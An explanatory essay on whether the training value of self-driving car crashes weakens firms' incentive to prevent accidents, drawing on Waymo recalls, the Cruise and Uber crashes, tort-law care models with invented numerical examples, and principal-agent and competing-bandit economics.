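# Perverse incentives when a firm's accidents double as valuable training data

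## How field failures become training data, and what liability is for

A data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. Companies that build self-driving cars depend on such loops because engineers cannot write down in advance everything a car will meet on the road. The data includes field failures, which are any errors a deployed system makes in real use, whether or not they cause harm. Each failure shows the company where its system is weak. Some failures injure people, so the same event can hurt a stranger and improve the company's product.

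An incentive is perverse when it rewards the outcome it should discourage. People who study AI companies disagree about whether the data flywheel creates a perverse incentive. Some argue that the value of the data weakens a company's motive to prevent accidents. Others reply that a serious accident costs the company far more than any recording of it could be worth, and a few argue that companies deploy too cautiously and learn too little. Judging between these views requires knowing what a self-driving company does with a failure and how accident law is meant to influence the company.

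### From the road to the next release

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel by August 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) outlines the company's feedback loop for turning driving data into improvements, and other developers have published parts of theirs.

The loop starts with a trigger, a rule that selects a short stretch of recording from the sensor data. In customer-owned cars, the rule often runs on board and saves and uploads the scene after hard braking or heavy steering, according to *Scaling curation for fleet data*, a blog post by the vendor Kognic. The carmaker Rivian likewise sends "pre-tagged instances" from its cars to its servers. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to review driving logs and flag events ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking.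 It also uses complaints from riders and local residents. Its fleet covers millions of miles a week, so human engineers review only the hardest cases.

Triage comes next, because many flagged events are flukes that would never recur. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, has automated this step with a tool named Meteor. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a case in which Meteor examined pedestrians that a model had missed and proposed that the model might need a visible head, torso and legs. Meteor then searched millions of hours of indexed driving for similar scenes, using queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does markedly worse on the retrieved scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the scenes on for training. If the archive holds too few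 examples, a second tool makes synthetic ones and varies the light, weather and road layout (Mobileye, *Diagnosing the long tail*, 2026).

The recordings also need labels, which tell the training software what each scene contains, and Waymo uses automatic labellers to add them. A model should not imitate a recording of bad driving, so Waymo uses software to generate a better response to the same event and trains the model on that response (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

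Waymo tests the retrained model in simulation before putting it on the road. Replaying the old recording is a poor test because the surrounding traffic repeats its original movements however the new model drives. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles react. Its newest simulator, described in February (Waymo, 2026), can also run "what if" versions of real events and generate scenes too rare to wait for, such as a lion in the street. Waymo releases the model once its safety reviewers find no unreasonable risk.

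### One failure, by date

A recall filing shows the loop running less smoothly than the companies' own descriptions suggest. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the folding sign that means traffic must wait. Waymo's field monitoring caught the error. The company later traced it to a software release of 20 August, which had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses, and with the new predictions, the software could classify a car as being in the bus's way and make it move off.

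Waymo gave the rest of the chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Engineers noticed a rising rate of such events and found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to ship a fix outside the normal schedule, and between 5 and 17 November it reached all 3,067 affected cars. The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known failure. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The filing documents detection, diagnosis, validation and release, but it mentions only "software changes", without specifying whether engineers retrained a model or edited a rule.

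The fix did not end the violations. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's letter of 5 November had told the district that updates were in place. Some of the five may involve cars still waiting for the update, but that explanation no longer held by mid-January, when the district's count stood at 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the January cases involved a new kind of failure, a human error that retraining the driving model does not by itself correct. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped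 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A company can also respond to a failure by driving less. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car met impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed, and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. Also in May, seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction around San Francisco Bay. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

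### Crashes, near misses and disengagements

In a crash, the car hits something or something hits it. For example, Waymo cars have struck gates and chains across roadways. These crashes injured nobody and led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. A near miss is a field failure that could have caused harm but did not. The Austin letter describes a clear example, in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

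A disengagement occurs when the human driver switches off or overrides the self-driving system during a drive, or when the system switches itself off. It may involve no danger, since a test driver can take over out of caution. A driverless taxi can also have a near miss without a disengagement, because nobody is at the wheel to take over.

A company's safety-critical data, which consists of recordings of crashes and near misses and the labels and analysis the company adds to them, is scarce. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with employees of self-driving companies, notes that the datasets companies share consist mostly of everyday driving. Their private logs do too, because most driving is uneventful. If a dangerous scene occurs once in ten million miles, Waymo's entire 200 million miles would contain about twenty examples.

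Ordinary training makes the scarcity worse, because a learning algorithm normally adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If that scene has probability *p*, a model that gets it wrong every time adds only an amount proportional to *p* to its average error, so training does little to correct it. More data of the same kind helps very slowly. In their account, error falls roughly as the number of samples raised to a small negative power, typically below 0.1 in size. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take about 10<sup>40</sup> times as much data. Their company, Mobileye, sells an alternative, and the exact figure shouldn't be relied on, but any exponent that small implies an impractical amount of data.

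The alternative is to train for the worst kind of scene instead of the average one. Mobileye looks for the nameable scenario where the model's average error is highest, gathers or generates many variations of it, trains on those, and repeats. The company can use a real failure to work out which scenario to look for.

### What accident law asks of a firm

Tort law determines whether someone injured by a car can recover the loss from whoever caused it. One purpose of the law is to compensate victims. Another, which economists have given at least as much attention, is to prevent accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them.

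In the standard model, as Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, meaning whatever it spends to make an accident less likely for a given amount of use. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as care rises, though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm *H*. The expected cost to society as a whole is then

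*x + p(x)H*

and the best level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that point the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. Beyond it, extra care costs more than the accidents it prevents.

In an invented example of how the legal rules work, an accident does $1 million of harm, and a firm that runs cars in one district for a year chooses among three levels of care. The legal standard of care is $30,000.

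| Care *x* | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total, and the firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence | Firm's cost with no liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Under strict liability, the party that causes harm pays for it however careful it was, so the court needs to measure only the harm. The firm bears both the cost of care and the full expected harm, *x + p(x)H*. This is the same sum that society wants to minimise, so the firm spends $30,000 on care.

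Under negligence, the party that causes harm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the court sets the standard at *x\**, the firm again spends $30,000, because spending any less would make it liable for the whole loss and it gains nothing by spending more. Negligence encourages only the kinds of care a court can observe, and Shavell gives how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror as an example of care it can't. Strict liability encourages that care too, because fewer accidents mean fewer payments whether or not anyone can prove why.

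The two rules differ in how much driving they lead the firm to do. Economists call this the activity level. For an AI company it is the deployment level, meaning how early and how widely the firm puts its system into use. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a negligence rule can produce the right care and still produce too much activity. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when it decides whether to expand. Using the table's figures, suppose a new district would bring in $45,000 a year before the cost of care. Under negligence the firm spends $30,000 on care, keeps $15,000 and enters, while people in the district bear $30,000 of expected harm. Society is $15,000 worse off. Under strict liability the firm would pay for both the care and the harm, $60,000 in total, so it stays out. In one of Shavell's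 examples, careful taxi drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit charge fares that are too low, carry too many passengers and cause too many accidents.

American courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, which affect individual units, and mainly negligence to design defects, which affect every unit of a product (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*). A driving error in software shared by a whole fleet looks more like a design defect. In the school-bus recall, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

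Both rules deter less when the firm does not pay for all the harm it causes. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. If the firm in the table bore only a quarter of the harm, taking no care would cost it $25,000 and meeting the standard $37,500, so it would spend nothing on care if no court or insurer could check. Customers cannot always push a firm to take more care. In a 1980 article, Shavell describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell one kitchen from another. They will not pay extra for a clean one, so without liability no restaurant gains by being clean. Robotaxi passengers may be in much the same position, and pedestrians do not choose which company's cars they encounter.

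In this model an accident is a pure loss, and the legal rules only determine who bears it. The model leaves out the recording of the accident, which the firm can label and train on to improve its product. The value of that recording could change how much care the firm takes and how widely it deploys the product.

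## The view that crash data gives firms a reason to tolerate accidents

A firm that learns something valuable from a crash loses less by it, so it has slightly less reason to pay to prevent the next one. This can be true even if no one at the firm wants an accident. A manager deciding whether to delay a release for another month of testing weighs the cost of the delay against the cost of the crashes the testing would prevent. If the firm profits from crash data, the manager puts the cost of those crashes slightly lower.

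Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Critics of testing on public roads and economists of accident law have supplied different parts of it, and employees of self-driving companies have described how much they value crash recordings.

### What the critics have argued

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety since the 1990s, comes closest to this view. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that companies had a "huge incentive to cut corners on safety" and rely on luck. The motives he named were deployment milestones and the next round of funding, not training data. He used the phrase "testing guinea pigs" for a narrower worry, that foreign companies under stricter rules at home might develop their technology on American roads. An American company could also learn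 from tests that injure other people.

Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, similarly call road users who may encounter self-driving cars "part of the natural experiments" that perfect the technology, at possible risk to their lives. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes someone who wrote a book on driving intelligence. That writer compares road testing with a drug trial and thinks a trial with so many deaths would have stopped, but concedes that the parallel is inexact. One difference is that a drug trial usually has a comparison group, and the comparison here would be human drivers, who also kill people.

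Missy Cummings, a former adviser at NHTSA, reviewed crashes that involved driver-assistance systems. In a story carried by MPR News (2025), she described seeing "crash after crash after crash", mostly of Teslas. Her evidence is about how often the cars crashed and doesn't show whether Tesla valued the recordings.

The claim that crash data is worth having comes from inside the companies. The twelve employees Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed regarded the safety knowledge in it as private and as a competitive edge. None reported using outside safety-critical data to design their cars, and one said that even the biggest companies "still only have their data". A company that wants a recording of a rare event therefore has to capture or produce it itself. The interviewees gave no dollar figure, though, and the datasets they prize include labels and analysis that took a lot of work to add, so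 a crash contributes only part of a dataset's value.

### Adding data to the care model

In the standard model of accident law, a firm spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident does harm *H*. Four more quantities bring in the data and the ways in which a firm's losses differ from the victims':

- *s* is the share of the harm that the firm pays for.
- *R* is what the firm loses in reputation and permits.
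- *V* is the private value of crash data, meaning what the firm gains from the data of one crash beyond what the same use without a crash would have taught it.
- *W* is the social value of crash data, meaning what everyone together gains from that same lesson, including harm avoided by other firms.

A crash then costs the firm *sH + R − V*, which is its stake in avoiding one. Society's stake is *H − W*. (*R* is missing from society's stake because the model assumes, for simplicity, that the riders and permits one firm loses go to other firms.) The firm chooses the care that minimises

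*x + p(x)(sH + R − V)*

while the best care for society minimises

*x + p(x)(H − W)*

The firm takes too little care whenever its stake is the smaller of the two.

The value of crash data gives a firm a perverse incentive only if the firm also bears less than the full harm or gains more from the data than society does. Suppose instead that *V* equals *W* and that the firm bears exactly the full harm, so that *sH + R = H*. The firm's stake and society's stake are then both *H − V*, and the firm chooses the care that is best for society. It spends less on care than it would if crashes yielded no useful data, and it should, because an accident that helps prevent later ones is a smaller loss than one that doesn't.

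The size of the effect depends on how quickly care reduces accidents. A convenient assumption is

*p(x) = a·exp(−x/c)*

Here *a* is the chance of a crash with no care at all, and each further *c* dollars of care cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was. An extra dollar of care then lowers the chance of a crash by *p/c*, which is worth *p/c* times the stake. The firm stops adding care where that saving falls to one dollar, so it chooses the accident rate

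*p = c / stake*

A firm with half the stake has twice the crashes. If the stake falls below *c/a*, the firm spends nothing on care.

In an invented example, a crash does $5 million of harm. The firm pays for 60% of the harm and loses another $1 million in reputation and permits, and the lesson is worth $0.5 million both to the firm and to society. The firm's stake in avoiding a crash is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = $3.5 million, and society's is 5 − 0.5 = $4.5 million. Crashes then happen at 4.5/3.5 times the best rate, or 29% above it. The table varies one or two of the assumptions at a time.

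| Case | Firm's stake | Society's stake | Crashes above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, *V = W* = $0.5m | $3.5m | $4.5m | 29% |
| Firm gains nothing, society still learns (*V* = 0) | $4.0m | $4.5m | 12.5% |
| Crash teaches nobody anything (*V = W* = 0) | $4.0m | $5.0m | 25% |
| Firm gains more than society (*V* = $1m) | $3.0m | $4.5m | 50% |
| Society gains more than the firm (*W* = $1.5m) | $3.5m | $3.5m | 0% |
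| Firm bears the full harm (*R* = $2m) | $4.5m | $4.5m | 0% |

If crashes taught nobody anything, the excess would be 25%, only four points below the base case. The difference between the first two rows is larger, at more than half of the excess, because the second row describes an unusual situation in which the firm cannot profit from its own crash data but everyone together still gains as much as before. When *V* equals *W*, the lesson lowers both stakes by the same amount, so the $1 million gap between them stays the same. The gap exists because the firm escapes $2 million of the harm and loses only $1 million in reputation and permits.

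The data does more damage when *V* exceeds *W*. That can happen if part of the firm's gain comes from taking customers from rivals, because the rivals' loss cancels that part for society. The "competitive edge" in the interviews may be partly of this kind. When the lesson spreads and other firms fix the same flaw, *W* exceeds *V*, and in the fifth row the difference exactly offsets the harm the firm escapes. The view therefore holds only if *V* is large compared with both *W* and the firm's other losses, which evidence that crash data is valuable doesn't establish by itself. The half-million in the example is only a round number, so evidence is needed on how much firms learn from a crash beyond what they learn from near misses and simulation.

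### Which failures are worth having

*V* differs greatly from one crash to the next. A recording is most useful when it reveals a situation that the engineers did not know their model handled badly. Once they can name the situation, they can search their archive for it or generate variations, and the next crash of the same kind adds little. One engineer told Sandhaus and colleagues that once a retrained model handled a scenario it had failed on, the team moved on to the next problem. Another interviewee's team used a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision, because a cyclist or motorcyclist would probably be lying there afterward, and a team needs to learn that sign only once.

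Repeated accidents are poor evidence for this view, because a company gains little new data from the tenth accident of the same kind. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, complains that robotaxi companies keep having the same accidents, such as passengers opening doors into oncoming traffic and cars continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. If a company tolerates these accidents, the likelier reasons are that they cost it little or that the flaw is hard to fix.

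A failure that one company has already seen can still be new to another. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Eight months later, in another of Bauranov's examples, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, and scraped five parked vehicles. In both cases the car moved after contact when it should have stayed put, and each company had its own recording to learn from.

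The novelty of a failure has little to do with its severity. A car that misjudges an object at the kerb may make the same mistake whether the object is a plastic bollard or a child, and engineers may learn nearly as much from hitting the bollard, which does far less harm. A firm would therefore much rather learn from minor failures than from grave ones. With the numbers above, a new kind of scrape that does $20,000 of damage and doesn't hurt the firm's reputation leaves the firm $488,000 better off. Society is $480,000 better off too, so the firm's incentive to welcome the scrape isn't perverse. Companies already pay for lessons of this kind. Sandhaus and colleagues list staged accidents with test vehicles among the ways companies collect crash data.

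Trouble arises when a failure hurts other people much more than it hurts the firm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Koopman gave Congress examples of such harms, including robotaxis that ran over charged fire hoses or blocked emergency vehicles. If an ambulance reaches a patient late, the family may never find out that a robotaxi held it up, and proving that the delay did the harm would be harder still. The company loses almost nothing and may learn something new, so it can benefit overall from a failure that does society serious harm. The view is more plausible for failures like these than for a crash that makes the national news.

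### Deploying sooner and more widely

Crash data could influence three decisions by a firm: how much care to take, how much to deploy, and how much to tell outsiders about a failure.

A firm that wants more rare events can get them by driving more, without driving less carefully. Most of what it learns from extra driving comes from miles without a crash. That learning gives the firm a reason to deploy, but it does not make crashes more welcome. *V* adds to the reason to deploy because it leads the firm to underestimate the cost of an expected crash, and therefore the cost of entering each new district.

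In the worked example, suppose that *c* is $45,000 and that a fleet in one district would have a 10% chance of a crash each year if the firm took no care. With a stake of $3.5 million, the firm spends about $92,300 a year on care and has a 1.29% chance of a crash. Its own expected cost from crashes is $45,000, so its total cost is $137,300. The total cost to society, which values the harm from a crash more highly, is about $150,200. If the service in that district is worth $140,000 a year, the firm enters and makes $2,700, while society loses $10,200. If the data were worth nothing to the firm, its total cost would be $143,300 and it would stay out.

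Timing could matter even more than scale. An immature system makes more kinds of mistakes per mile, so data on new mistakes is most plentiful when the system is most dangerous. The first company to learn a lesson has the longest time to profit from it. Competition also encourages early release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Koopman described "tremendous financial and competitive pressure" to deploy self-driving cars quickly. That pressure would exist even if crash recordings were worthless, so a hurried launch does not show that a company was after data.

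### Keeping the lesson private

After a crash, the firm must decide what to tell rivals, regulators and the public. Secrecy protects *V*, because a lesson gives the firm less of an advantage if rivals learn it too. Interviewees told Sandhaus and colleagues that shared crash data could reveal how a company defines safety, how it built its machine-learning systems and where its cars tend to fail.

It could also reveal who was legally at fault, so secrecy reduces *s* and *R* as well. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as has already happened in cyber insurance. Federal crash reports helped NHTSA build the case for a recall of Tesla's Autopilot system, MPR News reported, and Tesla's executives object that the reporting rule makes the company's safety record look worse than it is. The same rule lets a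 company report a crash but withhold the description as "confidential business information", according to a Fortune (2026) article about Tesla's robotaxis.

Secrecy in turn reduces the care a firm takes. Suppose, in the base case, that hiding the causes of crashes lowers the share of harm the firm pays for from 60% to 50%. Its stake drops to $3 million, and crashes rise from 29% to 50% above the optimum, even though the data is worth no more than before. Private arbitration can have a similar effect. Koopman objected to it because it lowers the manufacturer's expected cost per injury and keeps defects out of public discussion.

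None of this shows why a particular company stays silent. Cruise's report of the San Francisco crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A company that feared losing its permit would have had enough reason to leave that out, even if the recording had been useless as training data.

### Care that outsiders cannot see

If a regulator could observe care, it could require the best level, and the firm's stake would not matter. But much of a self-driving company's care lies in decisions such as how many simulated tests a release must pass or how long a known flaw may stay on the road while engineers work on it. Outsiders mostly see the crashes. NHTSA's reporting order leaves out near misses, system shutdowns and sensor failures, and the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Bauranov. Koopman expected the growing number of software updates to overwhelm the recall system,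 which already often acts only after significant harm.

This is the moral hazard part of the argument. The firm chooses how much care to take based on what it would itself lose in an accident, and the value of the data reduces that loss.

The effect could be largest under negligence, where *s* is zero for the crashes of a firm that meets the legal standard. If such a firm takes further care that courts can't check, it gains only *R − V* from each crash it prevents. In the example, the firm gains $0.5 million and society gains $4.5 million. If the public also blames somebody else for the crash, *R* may fall below *V*, in which case the firm gains from each crash.

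Crashes caused by other people's mistakes fit this pattern. In *The End of Accidents*, Wansley (2021) argues that the most advanced self-driving cars rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones that other road users cause. If a company escapes liability whenever a human was negligent, it will not invest in preventing those crashes. Wansley does not discuss training data, but a company could still learn from a recording of such a crash. Wansley proposes holding companies responsible for every crash in which their cars touch another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault, which would raise *s* where it is now lowest.

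When a partly automated car crashes, the human driver may take the blame while the manufacturer still receives the recording. Koopman urged Congress not to let companies shift responsibility in this way. Economists would expect manufacturers to take too little care as a result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Shavell, makes the general point that a rule that leaves one party without exposure to liability gives that party an incentive to under-invest in prevention.

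Hidden care can also be excessive. When courts judge care badly, carmakers cannot predict what standard they will face, and some may spend too much on safety to be sure of meeting it, as the Cato Institute pointed out in 2019. Strict liability avoids this problem. Insurers have sometimes helped policyholders argue their way out of liability, and no-fault rules leave less room for that, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). If a strict rule made the firm bear the full harm and *V* equalled *W*, the firm would choose the right level of care even if nobody could observe it.

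### Rewarding staff for learning quickly

Even a firm with the right stake may get too little care from its own employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may produce more but wear out the machine.

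In a self-driving company, the measurable task is learning. A manager can count the failures an engineer has fixed and the releases a team has shipped. Accidents that never happened are much harder to count. Suppose an engineer divides attention between learning work, *t₁*, and safety work, *t₂*. The company observes a noisy measure of each, *x₁* and *x₂*, and pays

*α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β*

where *β* is a fixed salary and the two *α*s are the rates of reward. In the main version of the model, the engineer's effort cost depends only on the total, *t₁ + t₂*. Moving an hour from safety to learning then costs the engineer nothing and raises expected pay by *α₁ − α₂*. If learning pays more, an engineer who cares only about pay gives safety no time at all. Most engineers have other reasons to care about safety, so the realistic prediction is a tilt towards learning.

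Serious crashes are so rare that a bonus tied to them would mostly reward luck, which makes it hard to fix the problem by raising the reward for safety. Employees dislike risky pay, so the company must compensate them for accepting it. When the measurement errors are independent, a reward rate *α₂* on a measure with variance *σ²* costs the company *½rα₂²σ²*, where *r* is the employee's aversion to risk. A very noisy measure therefore makes any substantial bonus expensive. The company can then protect safety work only by weakening the reward for learning as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any one task gets weaker as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and that the best contract may be a fixed wage.

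The argument holds for any *V*, but a high *V* makes the problem worse, because a company that values new lessons has more reason to reward the people who find them. The argument also applies to executives, since investors can see a launch in a new city but not the risk the company took to get there. Koopman similarly warned that executives trying to keep their companies viable might put milestones ahead of safety. The theory cannot show whether self-driving companies pay people this way, which depends on their contracts.

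Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy: put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A company can pay its engineers for fixing failures and give a separate group, on fixed salaries, the power to block a release. Waymo has safety reviewers who approve its releases. This separation protects safety only if the company does not also reward the reviewers for on-time releases.

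## The view that a serious accident costs more than its data is worth

People who take the opposite view argue that a serious accident harms a firm so much that no recording of it, however useful, could make up for the damage. In the care model, the firm's stake in avoiding a crash is *sH + R − V*. On this view, *R*, the loss of reputation and permits, is so large that *V*, the value of the data, barely matters.

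A robotaxi company needs riders, who can switch to a rival within minutes, and a permit, which a regulator can suspend overnight. A suspension also stops data collection, because a parked fleet records no driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that Cruise collisions in California's records fell to near zero after the state suspended the company's permits in 2023. Collisions fell because the driverless cars had stopped driving, which also ended their data collection. Even a company that cared only about data would want to avoid a crash that led to a suspension, because it would gain one recording and lose months of data from ordinary driving, including near misses.

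Lawsuits add to the cost of an accident, and may do so even when another driver is to blame. Marchant and Bazzi argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that because self-driving cars can avoid so many collisions, a lawyer can nearly always say the car should have avoided a particular crash. They also expect juries to be harsh. In December 2017, a motorcyclist ran into a Cruise test car in San Francisco. In their report, the police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors (GM), Cruise's owner, settled the case anyway. The terms are secret, so GM may have paid very little.

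### Uber after Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough for the car to stop. According to Marchant and Bazzi, Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the human operator was watching a television show on her phone.

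Within two days Uber was halting its tests in several cities, as CollisionWeek's *Uber Stops Autonomous Vehicle Testing After Pedestrian Fatality in Arizona* (2018) reported. It settled with Herzberg's relatives before the end of the month. In December 2020 it announced that it was selling its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up. According to the public relations executive Ronn Torossian, Uber handed over about 1,200 employees, invested $400 million in Aurora and received about 26% of Aurora's stock. The sale also saved Uber about $200 million a quarter.

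The crash plainly caused the halt. The sale is harder to attribute to the crash, because it came almost 33 months later and the firm might have sold such an expensive unit anyway.

### Cruise after San Francisco

Cruise had more to lose. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (CPUC 2023). On 2 October, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her.

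Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), they showed a video that ended at the car's first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but technical trouble kept that part from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy the same day. The written report they filed that afternoon still left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in a later report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

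On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Cruise halted driverless operations and recalled its cars nationwide. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million.

Three authorities later fined the company, all of them for what it had told regulators and none for the crash:

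- In June 2024 the utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal (2024)). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and CPUC had asked it to explain why it should not pay more.
- In September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty and closer oversight, which Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* describes.
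- In November 2024 Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

The concealment therefore cost about $2.1 million in fines, and the crash cost $8 million in compensation. The suspension cost far more than either, but that cost is hard to split between the crash and the concealment because the DMV's order gave two grounds. One was that the car's second movement suggested Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting someone. The other was misrepresentation. The safety ground did not depend on what Cruise disclosed, so an honest company might have lost its permits too. But the DMV acted only after it discovered the omission, and no one can know how it would have responded to a full account on 3 October.

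GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The decision surprised observers because GM's executives had insisted for over a year that the robotaxis would return, as Mathews (2024) recounts. The crash probably contributed to the decision by taking Cruise off the road while Waymo kept driving. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* lists the crash alongside regulatory red tape as a cause of Cruise's slow progress.

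GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. GM had already spent most of that money before the crash, so the crash could destroy only the profit GM still expected, and the full sum should not be counted as the cost of the accident. By late 2024, GM seems to have thought the expected profit was worth less than the cost of pursuing it.

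### How large the loss has to be

The Cruise crash cost far more than the recording could plausibly have been worth, even on a cautious estimate. Suppose Cruise was spending $1 billion a year, roughly what GM expected to save, and the suspension delayed it by only a month without reducing that spending. That month would have cost about $83 million, and compensation and fines bring the total to over $93 million. The actual interruption lasted much longer. A recording worth $0.5 million, the figure in the earlier worked example, would have offset less than 1% of the $93 million.

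Few crashes end this way, though, and a manager deciding how much to spend on care doesn't know in advance which ones will, so the decision depends on the average loss. If a suspension costs $1 billion and follows one crash in a thousand, it adds $1 million to *R* for the average crash, which equals the value of *R* in the earlier example. The table uses that example's other numbers, including society's stake of $4.5 million, and changes only the odds of a suspension.

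| Crashes that lead to a suspension | Average *R* | Firm's stake | Crashes relative to the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1m | $3.5m | 29% above |
| 1 in 500 | $2m | $4.5m | equal |
| 1 in 100 | $10m | $12.5m | 64% below |

So the view can hold for Cruise but not for the average crash. The firm takes too little care if suspensions are rare, even though the occasional one is ruinous, and more care than society would want if they are common enough, whatever it gains from the data.

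Fines do little to deter a company from hiding a crash. Cruise's fines totaled about $2 million. If fines were the only penalty, a firm whose permit was worth $1 billion would gain by hiding a crash whenever doing so raised its chance of keeping the permit by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The main deterrent is that a firm caught hiding a crash can lose its permit as a result, as may have happened to Cruise.

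### Losing the users a firm learns from

Reputation can discipline a firm without a regulator. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that compete for users and learn from serving them. Each firm has ten ways of serving a user, does not know at first which works best, and sees results only for its own users. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines that pay out at unknown rates.

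A greedy firm always uses whichever option looks best so far. An exploring firm sometimes tries others, which makes its service worse for a while but helps it find the best option. A firm with no competitor does better in the long run by exploring. In the simulations, however, firms compete for 2,000 users, who arrive one at a time and each pick the firm that did better for its last 100 users. If exploration lowers a firm's score early on, the firm enters what the paper calls a "death spiral", in which users leave, the firm has fewer people to learn from, and it falls further behind.

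The exploring firm's share of the market depends on the range of options and on how many users each firm serves before competition begins:

| Quality of the ten options | 20 earlier users | 250 earlier users | 500 earlier users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good or very bad | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly over a middle range | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One good, nine equally mediocre | 68% | 62% | 65% |

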